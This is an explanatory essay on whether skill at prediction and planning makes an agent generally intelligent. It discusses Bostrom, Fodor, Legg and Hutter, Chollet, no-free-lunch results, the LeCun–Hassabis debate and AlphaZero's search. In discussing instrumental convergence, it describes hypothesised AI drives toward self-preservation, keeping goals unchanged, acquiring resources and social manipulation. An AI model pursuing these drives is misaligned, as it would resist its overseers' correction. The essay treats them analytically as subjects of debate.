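# Whether skill at prediction and planning makes an agent generally intelligent or only narrowly capable

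## Prediction and planning as a definition of intelligence

An agent is anything that pursues a goal, such as a person, an animal or a computer program. Nearly every agent does better if it can predict and plan. Predicting means assigning probabilities to what the agent will observe, including what it would observe if it took a particular action. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by comparing their predicted results against a goal. Together they make up instrumental skill, so named because it is valuable for the goals it helps an agent reach. Some influential writers on artificial intelligence (AI) define intelligence as this skill.

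People who call someone intelligent, however, usually expect her to handle problems she has never met before. A weather model forecasts rain better than almost any person and does nothing else. A domain is a set of tasks that share the same kinds of states, actions and regularities, such as weather forecasting or chess. An agent is narrowly capable if it performs well in one or a few domains and has little or no ability in others. General intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many domains, including unfamiliar ones. Whether skill at prediction and planning makes an agent generally intelligent, or can be confined to one domain, depends partly on what "intelligence" means and partly on how anyone could build a mind.

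### Two agents with unlike goals

Prediction and planning are central to these debates because of a thesis that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals, meaning goals they pursue for their own sake, have reason to pursue many of the same means. Bostrom argues that some intermediate aims would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably adopt them. He lists staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own reasoning, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. He credits the underlying idea to two earlier papers by Stephen Omohundro.

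Bostrom imagines, for example, one agent whose sole goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and another that calculates decimal places of pi indefinitely. The sand counter has to estimate when the tide will cover a strip of beach, how long a square metre takes to count, and how much sand the wind will carry from counted plots to uncounted ones. It then compares possible orders of work and picks the one with the smallest expected error. The pi calculator has to estimate how soon a disk will fail and whether the electricity will last, and decide whether to start now or first obtain a better computer. Suppose a machine ten times as fast takes a hundred days to obtain, both machines work at a steady rate, and the agent can't run the old one while it waits. Waiting is then better only if the agent expects to operate for more than about 111 days, including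 the wait.

Both agents need forecasts and plans and would gain from better ones, but hardly any forecast that helps one would help the other. Bostrom himself writes that the usefulness of a cognitive ability depends on an agent's final goals and situation. So convergence explains why almost any agent would want to predict and plan, but it doesn't follow that an agent that predicts and plans well for one goal could do so for another.

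### What "in general" adds to the definition

In the 2012 paper, Bostrom first roughly equates intelligence with "the capacity for instrumental reasoning". A few paragraphs later he spells this out as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", where means-ends reasoning is working out which steps would achieve a given end. He uses the longer wording again in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

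Bostrom wanted a thin notion of intelligence because he was also defending the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. One of his examples comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Some philosophers would call him irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still plan impeccably and so be highly intelligent. He allows some limits to the thesis, since a very unintelligent system might be unable to hold a complicated goal. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), which compares Bostrom's paper with the matching chapter of his book, notes that he had stopped calling these limits "weak" by the time of the book.

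The longer definition is ambiguous because it ends with "in general". The phrase can set a minimum breadth, so that an agent counts as intelligent only if it predicts and plans well about subjects of every sort. It can also simply round off a list, as in "carpentry, plumbing and household repairs in general", so that the definition names a type of skill without fixing how many subjects the skill must cover. A chess program meets the definition only on the second reading, because it works out the opponent's likely replies and picks moves by their consequences, but can do this only in chess.

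If breadth is part of the definition, then intelligence in Bostrom's sense is general by stipulation, and we learn nothing about chess programs or weather models from that. A system that forecasts superbly in only one domain doesn't count as intelligent. If the definition instead names a type of skill, the claim that this skill makes an agent general is a claim about minds, and it could be false.

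The wording of Bostrom's definition favours reading intelligence as a type of skill, but he mostly uses the word in ways that require breadth. He adds in a parenthesis that an agent could be superintelligent "without having full instrumental rationality in every domain". That fits the type reading, although an agent can lack full rationality in a domain and still have a lot of it there. In support of breadth, he writes that an intelligent search for plans can serve any goal, and goals come from every domain. His 2014 definition of superintelligence explicitly requires breadth, describing an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

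Other authors define intelligence more explicitly, but they disagree about whether breadth is part of it. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) quotes two of the standard definitions. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) measure intelligence by an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Stuart Russell (2019), also a computer scientist, calls an entity intelligent if what it does is likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived, and does not require it to succeed in a range of environments.

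Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat skill and breadth as separate measurements. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines an intelligence as anything that does the work of predicting and "steering", their word for planning together with decision-making, design and getting round obstacles. They compare the word "engine", which covers both rocket motors and hamster wheels because of what these do, whatever is inside them. By this standard the stock market predicts short-term share prices and the chess program Stockfish steers chessboards, though both are narrow. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* treats breadth as the range of environments in which a system can predict and steer. Breadth is a matter of degree, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody yet has a mature formal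 theory of it. Theirs is the most useful of these vocabularies here, because skill and breadth have to be separated before one can ask how they are related.

Prediction, unlike breadth, does have an exact measure. Suppose a forecaster thinks a blue sky 80 per cent likely, and its reward equals the probability it gave to whatever then happens. An honest forecast earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while a false claim of certainty earns 0.8. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64 for the honest forecast, which leaves out the second product.) The remedy is to score the logarithm of the probability instead. If an event has probability *p* and the forecaster reports *q*, the average score is

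*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*),

which is highest when *q* equals *p*. A false claim of certainty now brings an infinite penalty every time the event fails to happen. The total also stays the same if one splits a question about sky and ground into two, because log P(blue and dry) = log P(blue) + log P(dry, given blue). But any such score is a score on some set of questions. A system could get the best attainable result on tomorrow's sky and have no forecast about anything else, so even a perfect measure of accuracy is silent on breadth.

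### Three senses of "intelligence" in one argument

James Fodor (2018), in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Bostrom's book uses the word "intelligence" in three ways and shifts between them. By his account, intelligence on page 22 is the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans perform. On pages 70 and 76 it is a single measurable quantity, something like general cognitive effectiveness. On page 107 it is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

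Fodor thinks these can quite easily exist without one another. Human cognitive tasks call on many skills, which sometimes support one another, sometimes have little connection and sometimes interfere. The single quantity resembles IQ, or the general factor that psychologists extract from the correlations among test scores. IQ tests mostly examine memory and mathematical, spatial and verbal reasoning, which he considers quite different from prediction and planning. The human-task sense also ties breadth to a human level of performance. The entry *general intelligence* on the GreaterWrong site separates breadth from level of performance, so that a mind could be weaker than a human one and still much more general than a chimpanzee's.

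The shifting matters because Bostrom's claims rely on different meanings of intelligence. His book argues that a machine somewhat better than people at designing AI would improve itself, become better at improving itself, and so improve ever faster. In the simplest version, one quantity *I* grows in proportion to its own level, d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, which gives exponential growth. Fodor points out that if intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, there is no single variable to put into the equation. Bostrom also expects the machine to acquire "superpowers": intelligence amplification, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. That is reasonable for a machine that already does everything humans do. He also expects that it could keep an absurd goal such as maximising paperclips, which Fodor finds believable of a machine that only plans, but hard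 to believe of a mind that also weighs moral dilemmas and examines its own desires. (*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) later made a similar objection, which Häggström rejected.) Fodor rates the outcomes as follows.

| Sense of "intelligence" | Quick rise far beyond human level | All the superpowers | Absurd goals | Goals stay fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human cognitive tasks | Highly unlikely | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
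| One measurable quantity | Likely | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Unclear |
| Prediction and planning | Unclear | Highly unlikely | Likely | Likely |

He admits that the ratings are vague and subjective. His case rests on there being no row in which every outcome is likely.

In the table entry most relevant to generality, Fodor rates it "highly unlikely" that a machine skilled only at prediction and planning would develop the superpowers. He argues that scientific research, competent use of language and social manipulation take far more than means-ends reasoning, though such reasoning may help with them. In the text, however, he says only that it is "unclear" whether such a machine would develop these skills, and he gives no argument for the stronger rating.

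Fodor's claim also depends on reading the definition as naming one type of skill. Choosing a sentence for its effect on a listener is planning, and estimating that effect is prediction. An agent that did both well in conversation with people would already have social skill and a good part of language. So Fodor is probably right about a planner that has only ever dealt with chess positions, but he is wrong, almost by definition, about an agent that predicts and plans well on every subject. He describes prediction and planning as just one of the many human cognitive abilities, and a defender of Bostrom could answer that many of the others consist of prediction and planning.

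In a related reply, one commenter under the post suggested that a few features of the human mind might account for nearly all of our reasoning ability. A machine with those features would then improve across many fields at once, whether or not a single number described its ability. The commenter's example was the author Tim Ferriss, who credits his success at languages, investing and writing to a few habits, such as learning how to learn and watching skilled people closely. This is weak evidence because, as another participant answered, successful people tend to make up stories about their success, and nobody hears from those who had the same habits and failed.

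Fodor replied that he saw good reason to doubt that such a small set of features exists. He wrote that human intelligence doesn't seem to work that way, that progress in AI had come from many functions and optimisations for particular tasks, and that the burden of proof lay with Bostrom. The point about the burden is fair, but the appeal to the history of AI, made in December 2018, is out of date. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the answer could now be yes or no, depending on what one means, whereas the chess computer Deep Blue was clearly narrow. The existence of a system that might count as general is evidence that AI has produced more than special-purpose devices, but it doesn't show that prediction and planning are the few features in question.

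A different commenter agreed that the abilities may be distinct but argued that runaway growth is still possible, since they could strengthen one another. For example, suppose two abilities, *x* and *y*, each improve the other but not themselves: d*x*/d*t* = *y* and d*y*/d*t* = *x*. Their sum then grows in proportion to itself, so it grows exponentially, as a single self-improving ability would. Fodor accepted this possibility but replied that abilities might equally well hold one another back. An outside observer may be unable to distinguish two abilities that rise together from a single ability.

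### Construct validity

Psychologists met this difficulty long ago with tests of anxiety, aggressiveness and intelligence. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test or definition captures the property its makers had in mind. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set out the idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* for cases in which no single outside standard fully defines the property. In those cases, researchers have to look at the whole pattern of what a test does and doesn't correlate with.

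They illustrate it with an invented test. Scores on it correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam (a correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 none). The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Further results support the anxiety reading. The test correlates .45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness, .55 with how badly people think under painful electric shocks, and .68 with an established anxiety scale. Its correlations with social class, vocational aims and values are negligible, which rules out ambition, because a measure of ambition should correlate with them.

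*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) made this practice an explicit requirement. A measure must agree with measures of the same property taken by different methods, and diverge from measures of other properties. The paper's classic example of failure is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936 alongside a test of mental alertness. The social test's sense-of-humour section correlated .30 and .31 with two other sections of the same test, but .48 with the comprehension section of the mental alertness test. On those figures, "social intelligence" was not separate from mental alertness. This counts slightly against Fodor's view that social skill needs a good deal more than reasoning, though a written test of humour and of memory for names and faces may have missed most of what makes people good with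 other people.

Cronbach and Meehl report a contrary case, in which the psychologist Porteus found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain operations while their scores on ordinary verbal tests held steady. Porteus concluded that the maze was the better measure of planning. If he was right, planning can fail while verbal ability survives, so the two are different properties. But mazes may simply be more sensitive to any kind of brain damage. Evidence of patients whose verbal scores fell while their maze scores held steady would help rule that out.

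Evidence of this sort can settle little between people who mean different things by a word. Cronbach and Meehl imagine two psychologists, one of whom uses "aggressiveness" only for open assault, while the other also includes repressed hostility. The same results persuade one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. Arguments over whether a champion chess program is intelligent often have this form. Its victories are excellent evidence of a type of skill but almost no evidence of breadth, so people who haven't said which they mean by "intelligent" can keep trading examples without settling the disagreement.

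Once the meaning of "prediction" is fixed, one could test it as Campbell and Fiske suggest, with domains in place of methods. If people who forecast the weather well also tend to forecast elections well, and this link is stronger than the link between either skill and an ability such as vocabulary, then "prediction" refers to a property that people carry from one domain to another. If accuracy in each domain goes only with knowledge of that domain, the word covers several separate skills. Even a clear result would apply only to the minds in the sample. People have similar brains and schooling, so two abilities that always occur together in them might still be separate in a machine.

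### Three separate questions

Whether "good at predicting and planning" means the same thing as "generally intelligent" is a matter of definition. It is fairly clear that they mean the same thing only if the definition of the skill includes breadth. That leaves open what breadth consists of, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal account of it.

Concepts that differ in meaning can still apply to the same things. "Animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" mean different things, but nearly every vertebrate has both. Definitions therefore can't settle whether anyone can build a strong predictor or planner that works in only one domain, or whether something about accurate models of the world or methods of planning forces the skill to extend to other domains. The relevant evidence comes from existing machines, the mechanisms of prediction and planning, and the way abilities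 cluster in people and animals.

A narrow agent may also become more general. Bostrom lists improving one's own reasoning among the convergent means, so a narrow agent that can change itself might have a reason to broaden its abilities. Whether it would depends on its goals and situation. Bostrom observes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own, and that intelligence has costs as well as benefits. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

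## What makes a predictor or planner general

Comparing how broadly two agents can predict and plan requires deciding which environments count and how much weight to give each. Legg and Hutter (2007) made both decisions explicit in a formula in *Universal Intelligence*.

### A weighted sum over environments

Their agent and environment take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's universal intelligence is

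Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, defined as a rule for choosing an action given everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that sets the probability of each next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a fixed computer, called the "reference machine". The reward represents the goal, so chess played to win and chess played to lose are two environments, and the sum covers different goals as well as different surroundings.

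Legg and Hutter could not weight the environments in E equally because E is infinite. They halve an environment's weight for each extra bit in its description, so simple environments count most. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. Under these weights, an agent that bets on the simpler rule does better on average. The weights depend on an environment's complexity, not its difficulty, so an intricate world in which every action earns the full reward gets little weight even though it is easy.

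The weight given to each environment can determine whether a specialist or a generalist scores higher overall. In an invented example, the specialist is perfect in environment A and poor in B and C, while the generalist is fairly good in all three.

| | A | B | C | Total with weights 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | Total with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.82 |
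| Generalist | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If A has weight *w* and the other two share the rest, the specialist scores 0.1 + 0.9*w*. It overtakes the generalist when *w* passes 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56.

Legg and Hutter's weights can easily cross that line. Suppose B and C have descriptions of equal length and the three weights are scaled to add up to 1. If A's description is one bit shorter, A gets half the weight and the generalist wins by 0.60 to 0.55. If it is two bits shorter, A gets two thirds and the specialist wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The length of a description depends on the reference machine, much as the length of a sentence depends on the language. Changing the machine alters these lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount may well exceed two bits. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the machine can change how agents rank. They expect the effect to be minor for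 highly intelligent agents if the machine is simple, but concede that nobody has found an elegant way to choose the right machine.

An agent that does better than another in every environment ranks higher whatever the weights are. But a specialist and a generalist each do better in some environments, so which one ranks higher depends partly on which environments the judge cares about.

Legg and Hutter argue informally, without calculating scores, that narrow agents do badly under their weighting of environments. They compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. The learner repeats the action with the best record 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. Deep Blue excels at chess, but chess has little weight because it takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue can't exploit even trivial regularities in other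 environments. The basic learner does better overall because almost every environment contains some regularity it can use.

Planning further ahead raises the basic learner's score. In another of their examples, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. Over two turns, resting earns less than a fifth as much as climbing and sliding. An agent that considers only the next reward rests unless a random move sends it up the slide, while one that adds up two predicted rewards climbs. Many environments have delayed rewards, so the extra step of planning makes the agent more general as well as better at this task.

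AIXI, a theoretical agent that only predicts and plans, gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far. It then picks the action with the highest expected reward over all possible futures. No computer could run AIXI, since no program can calculate K for every environment. In this framework, AIXI's generality comes from its range of hypotheses. Given only hypotheses about chess opponents, the same procedure would play superb chess and have no other ability.

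Because K is incomputable, nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter had suggested testing agents on a random sample of environments. This would give an estimate, but the tester would still have to choose a reference machine.

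### Skill already present and skill still to be learned

An agent can do well in many environments because it learns fast or because its developers built in the answers. Slow learners score lower on Legg and Hutter's measure, since an agent loses reward while it works out which environment it is in. But the measure does not penalize an agent for knowledge it had at the start. The AI researcher François Chollet considers that a serious fault in any measure of intelligence. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues that developers can give a system as much skill as they like at a task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data.

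He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some scope of tasks. In outline, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

and the system's intelligence is the average over the scope. Priors are the share of a good solution that the system contained before training. Experience is the amount of relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training. Value is how much the judge cares about the task, and Chollet says plainly that this is subjective.

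Generalisation difficulty measures how far a good solution differs from the shortest program that would have been perfect in training, allowing for what the system already contained. In Chollet's example, points on a line are labelled "true" or "false", and a system is given two of them, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The rule "true if above zero" is very short and fits both, but it fails on a later point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one gets the new point right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. The extra length has no apparent benefit until the third point arrives.

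Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, both starting with priors of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.5 and the other 1.1, their ratios are 0.6/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1 and 0.6/(0.1 + 1.1) = 0.5. Chollet therefore counts the first as twice as intelligent, despite their equal skill.

By Legg and Hutter's measure, a program that can learn any board game, and nothing else, scores higher than Deep Blue because it also earns rewards in simple games such as noughts and crosses, which have more weight than chess. But it can still score lower than a mediocre learner with broader abilities. If board games hold a tenth of the total weight, and the program scores 0.9 on them and 0.1 elsewhere, its total is 0.18, while a learner that scores 0.3 everywhere has a total of 0.3.

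How intelligent Chollet would judge the program to be depends on the scope and on how much practice it needs. If the scope is board games and the program masters a new game in a few dozen matches, it may be more intelligent than any person. If it needs millions of matches, it scores poorly even when it plays just as well. If the scope is all human tasks, most of the terms in its average are zero. Board games form one domain because they share turns, boards and fixed rules, so the program is narrow however quickly it learns.

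A system with every skill already built in could collect high rewards across many environments and do well by Legg and Hutter's measure, but Chollet would rate it very low because it has nothing left to learn. That low rating seems right if intelligence is a process of learning, but odd if the word is supposed to describe what an agent can do. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, expresses a similar reservation, that efficiency at acquiring skills is a manifestation of intelligence but the everyday notion probably doesn't reduce to it. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. General intelligence needs something from both measures, because an agent has to learn in unfamiliar domains and needs skill to reach its goals there.

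Chollet also grades systems by how far they can go beyond what they have met before. The lowest grade is for systems that face no novelty, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility. The next is local generalisation, which means handling new examples of a known task, as when a classifier labels photographs of cats it has never seen. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the makers didn't foresee, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, before today's language models, Chollet thought that only humans, and possibly some other animals, had reached extreme generalisation, and that even the most advanced AI arguably fell short of broad generalisation.

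### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Wolpert and Macready proved in 1997 that no learner is efficient over every scope, in one sense of "every". *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) sets out the assumptions of their theorem. If all functions from one finite set to another are equally probable, any two methods of searching for, say, a function's highest value perform equally well on average.

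For example, suppose there are three boxes, A, B and C, each either holding a coin or empty, and all eight arrangements are equally likely. One searcher opens A, then B if A held a coin and C if it didn't. Another always opens C and then B. Each finds two coins in two of the arrangements, one coin in four and none in two. The first searcher gains nothing by using the contents of A to choose the next box because, when all arrangements are equally likely, an open box carries no information about a closed one.

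If B always matches A, the first searcher averages 1.25 coins and the second still averages 1. If B is always the opposite of A, the first searcher's average drops to 0.75, which is as far below 1 as 1.25 is above it. More generally, a method performs well to the extent that it is aligned with the probabilities of the problems it meets (Wolpert 2020, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*). A companion theorem shows that, under common measures of error, all learning methods predict unseen cases equally well when their accuracy is averaged uniformly over every function that might have produced the data.

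The usual reply is that nobody lives in such a world. Chollet points out that our universe, with its particular laws of physics, is itself a specialised environment. The mathematics supports him, because the theorem holds only under rather special conditions. According to Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, it holds for a finite set of equally likely functions only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling which input gets which value, for any function in the set, must produce a function that is also in the set. They consider this unlikely for the kinds of problem that matter in practice. Shuffling the heights on a map of hills, for instance, would put summits next to points at sea level. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* reaches a similar conclusion for functions of real numbers, where the no-free-lunch property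 holds only in a few extreme cases.

Wolpert agrees that the theorem isn't an argument for assuming a uniform distribution, but he says that knowing the distribution is uneven isn't enough to choose a method. One also has to know in which direction it is uneven, as the coin example shows. He describes two scientists with the same list of learning methods. One follows standard practice and picks the method that best predicts data held back for testing, while the other picks the method that predicts it worst. On average over all possible functions, the second does as well as the first. Practically everyone prefers the first scientist's rule and so assumes something about the world that makes it work, but Wolpert says nobody has managed to state that assumption formally.

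Legg and Hutter's weights, which favour simple environments, are one attempt to say which environments are likely. Wolpert objects that similar work, which uses description length to escape the theorem, simply assumes a favourable distribution. He is right that the preference for simplicity is an assumption, but it is a very broad one. The regularities of weather, chess and conversation differ in almost every detail, yet all of them can be simpler than noise. So the theorem rules out a predictor that is better than its rivals everywhere, but allows one that is good wherever there are fairly simple patterns. Whether anyone can build such a predictor with realistic data and computing power is a separate question.

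### LeCun and Hassabis on general and universal intelligence

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued in public about whether generality exists. LeCun had said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, in The Decoder, reports his argument and Hassabis's reply.

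LeCun defines intelligence as the ability to predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan, but he denies that intelligence is general. *Learning Abstractions*, an interview (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), describes an agent with a world model, an internal representation that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and returns the next state. To plan, the agent fixes a target state and searches for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will lead there. An agent could fit this description with a model that covers only one domain.

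LeCun thinks people seem general to themselves only because they can't see what they are unable to do. His favourite evidence is chess. A cheap gadget beats nearly everyone at it because people lack the memory and speed to explore many lines of play. Hassabis called him "just plain incorrect" and said he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts that any finite system must specialise to some extent in what it is learning about, but he considers a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He believes brains and large AI models both approximate Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

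The chess example is weaker than LeCun suggests because it concerns level of performance, not breadth. An agent that scores 0.6 everywhere is still a generalist. Chollet has better evidence for the same conclusion. People can quickly find nearly the shortest route through a small number of points on a map. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes next to the farthest point. Only the goal has changed, so the skill seems to depend on how closely the task resembles ordinary navigation. Chollet compares the mind to the body, which evolved for life on the savanna and can also swim across lakes and climb Everest, but could not function on the surface of Venus.

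Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has a different weakness. A laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but a laptop with only a chess program can only play chess. Generality depends on whether a system can find the right program from experience in a reasonable time. With unlimited time, this would take little intelligence because, as Legg and Hutter note, simply trying a vast number of solutions might eventually work. Once Hassabis adds a time limit, he is describing finite systems, which he agrees must specialise.

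LeCun and three co-authors made roughly this reply a few weeks later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, which they doubt, limits of memory, time and attention restrict people to a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but it shows less than they suppose, because nearly all possible functions have no pattern and no finite agent could predict more than a tiny fraction of them. Every possible agent would score almost zero on this measure, so it can't distinguish a human from a chess program.

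Much of the disagreement is therefore about what human abilities should be compared with. People are specialists relative to all possible problems, but very general relative to the problems of a hunter-gatherer's life. Neither LeCun nor Hassabis seems to dispute either statement. LeCun and Manyika record that LeCun is certain machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, so his denial of generality does not mean he expects AI to stay narrow.

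### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

The remaining disagreement is about what researchers should try to build. Goldfeder and colleagues want to drop the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) and aim for what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system qualifies if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure this intelligence by how quickly a system learns new skills.

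They reject the existing definitions as unachievable, inconsistent or impossible to assess. They find Chollet's inconsistent because he calls human intelligence general while admitting that it is general only in a limited sense, though they say his definition is otherwise the closest to theirs. They call Legg and Hutter's unachievable because no finite system could perform strongly in all computable environments. That objection fails because Legg and Hutter offer a scale, which can rank real agents even if none of them gets near the top.

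Goldfeder and colleagues make the same complaint about Morris and colleagues' 2024 definition of AGI as broad generality combined with performance at or above human level. But that definition usefully separates breadth from level of performance, since a single measure could give a chess engine and a bright child the same score.

Goldfeder and colleagues base part of their case for specialisation on the no-free-lunch theorem, which, as we have seen, has little force outside a uniform average over all problems. They also argue that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should perform better. This assumes that the system spreads its energy fairly evenly and that effort on one task doesn't help with another. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can improve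 performance when the tasks share an underlying structure, but experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry, but their own goal is extremely broad. They want a system that can learn to beat people at every human task, and at useful tasks beyond those. Such a system has general intelligence in the ordinary sense, even if it produces a separate specialist for each task, because its ability to produce those specialists is general.

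Measuring such a system by how fast it learns raises two problems that older definitions also faced. First, a system that already contains a finished protein-folding program will "learn" to fold proteins at once, which is why Chollet deducts for prior knowledge. Second, combining speeds on different tasks requires weights. Suppose one system learns protein folding in a day and laundry folding in 100 days, while another takes 40 days for each. With equal weights, the second is faster, averaging 40 days against 50.5. If protein folding gets 90% of the weight, the first is faster, averaging 10.9 days against 40. Goldfeder and colleagues count tasks beyond human ability only if they have "utility", but they leave the word undefined and say its exact definition is largely beside the point. Yet which of these two systems counts as more intelligent depends on that definition.

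## Predictors and planners confined to one domain

A machine or animal that predicts or plans superbly in one domain but can do almost nothing else would show that the skill can exist without general intelligence. Game-playing programs are the most familiar candidates, and their planning is easy to follow step by step.

### How AlphaZero plans

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with random moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Given a board position, the network produces a probability for each move, higher for moves that look more promising, and an estimate of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1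 for a win.

Chess has too many continuations for a computer to examine them all, so AlphaZero uses its network's outputs to choose which ones to explore. It simulates a series of short games from the current position. At each step it favours moves that the network rates as promising, that did well in earlier simulations, and that it has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates the result from there, and AlphaZero includes that estimate in the running average for every move that led to the position.

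Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the exact rule for AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, whose search is similar. Apart from a term that hardly matters until a position has had thousands of visits, each move's priority is

*Q* + 1.25 × *P* × √*N* ÷ (1 + *n*).

*Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the network's probability for it, *n* is the number of simulations that have tried it, and *N* is the number that have tried any move from that position. Here is an invented position after 100 simulations.

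| Move | *Q* | *P* | *n* | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 79 | 0.60 + 0.08 = 0.68 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 19 | 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62 |

A has the better average, but the next simulation tries B because the search has examined it much less. If B then does badly, its average falls and the search goes back to A. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

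During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move. It adjusted the network to bring the network's move probabilities closer to the share of the search's visits that each move received, and its estimates closer to the results of the games. Improving the network improved the search, which then gave the network better examples to learn from. Training for chess took nine hours, during which 5,000 specialised processors generated 44 million games.

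AlphaZero then played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a champion chess program, and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second while Stockfish examined 70 million, so its advantage was in choosing which positions to examine. In 100 games of shogi against the champion program Elmo, it won 90, drew 2 and lost 8.

Each trained player could play only one game, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each. The chess network chooses among 4,672 encoded moves on an 8 × 8 board. It couldn't play shogi even badly, because shogi players may put captured pieces back on the board and the chess network has no output for such a move.

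*Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first to show that a program can be both general and strong. That is true of the learning method, which worked for chess, shogi and Go with almost no changes. But people had to set it up for each game, and all three games belong to one domain.

### Learning the rules as well

AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules, so it could compute the position each move would produce. MuZero has to learn to predict the effects of its moves. One part of its network turns what it observes into an internal list of numbers. Another takes that list and a possible action, and returns a new list and the expected reward. A third estimates from each list which actions are promising and how much reward will follow. Training improves only the accuracy of these predictions, so the numbers needn't contain enough information to reconstruct the board.

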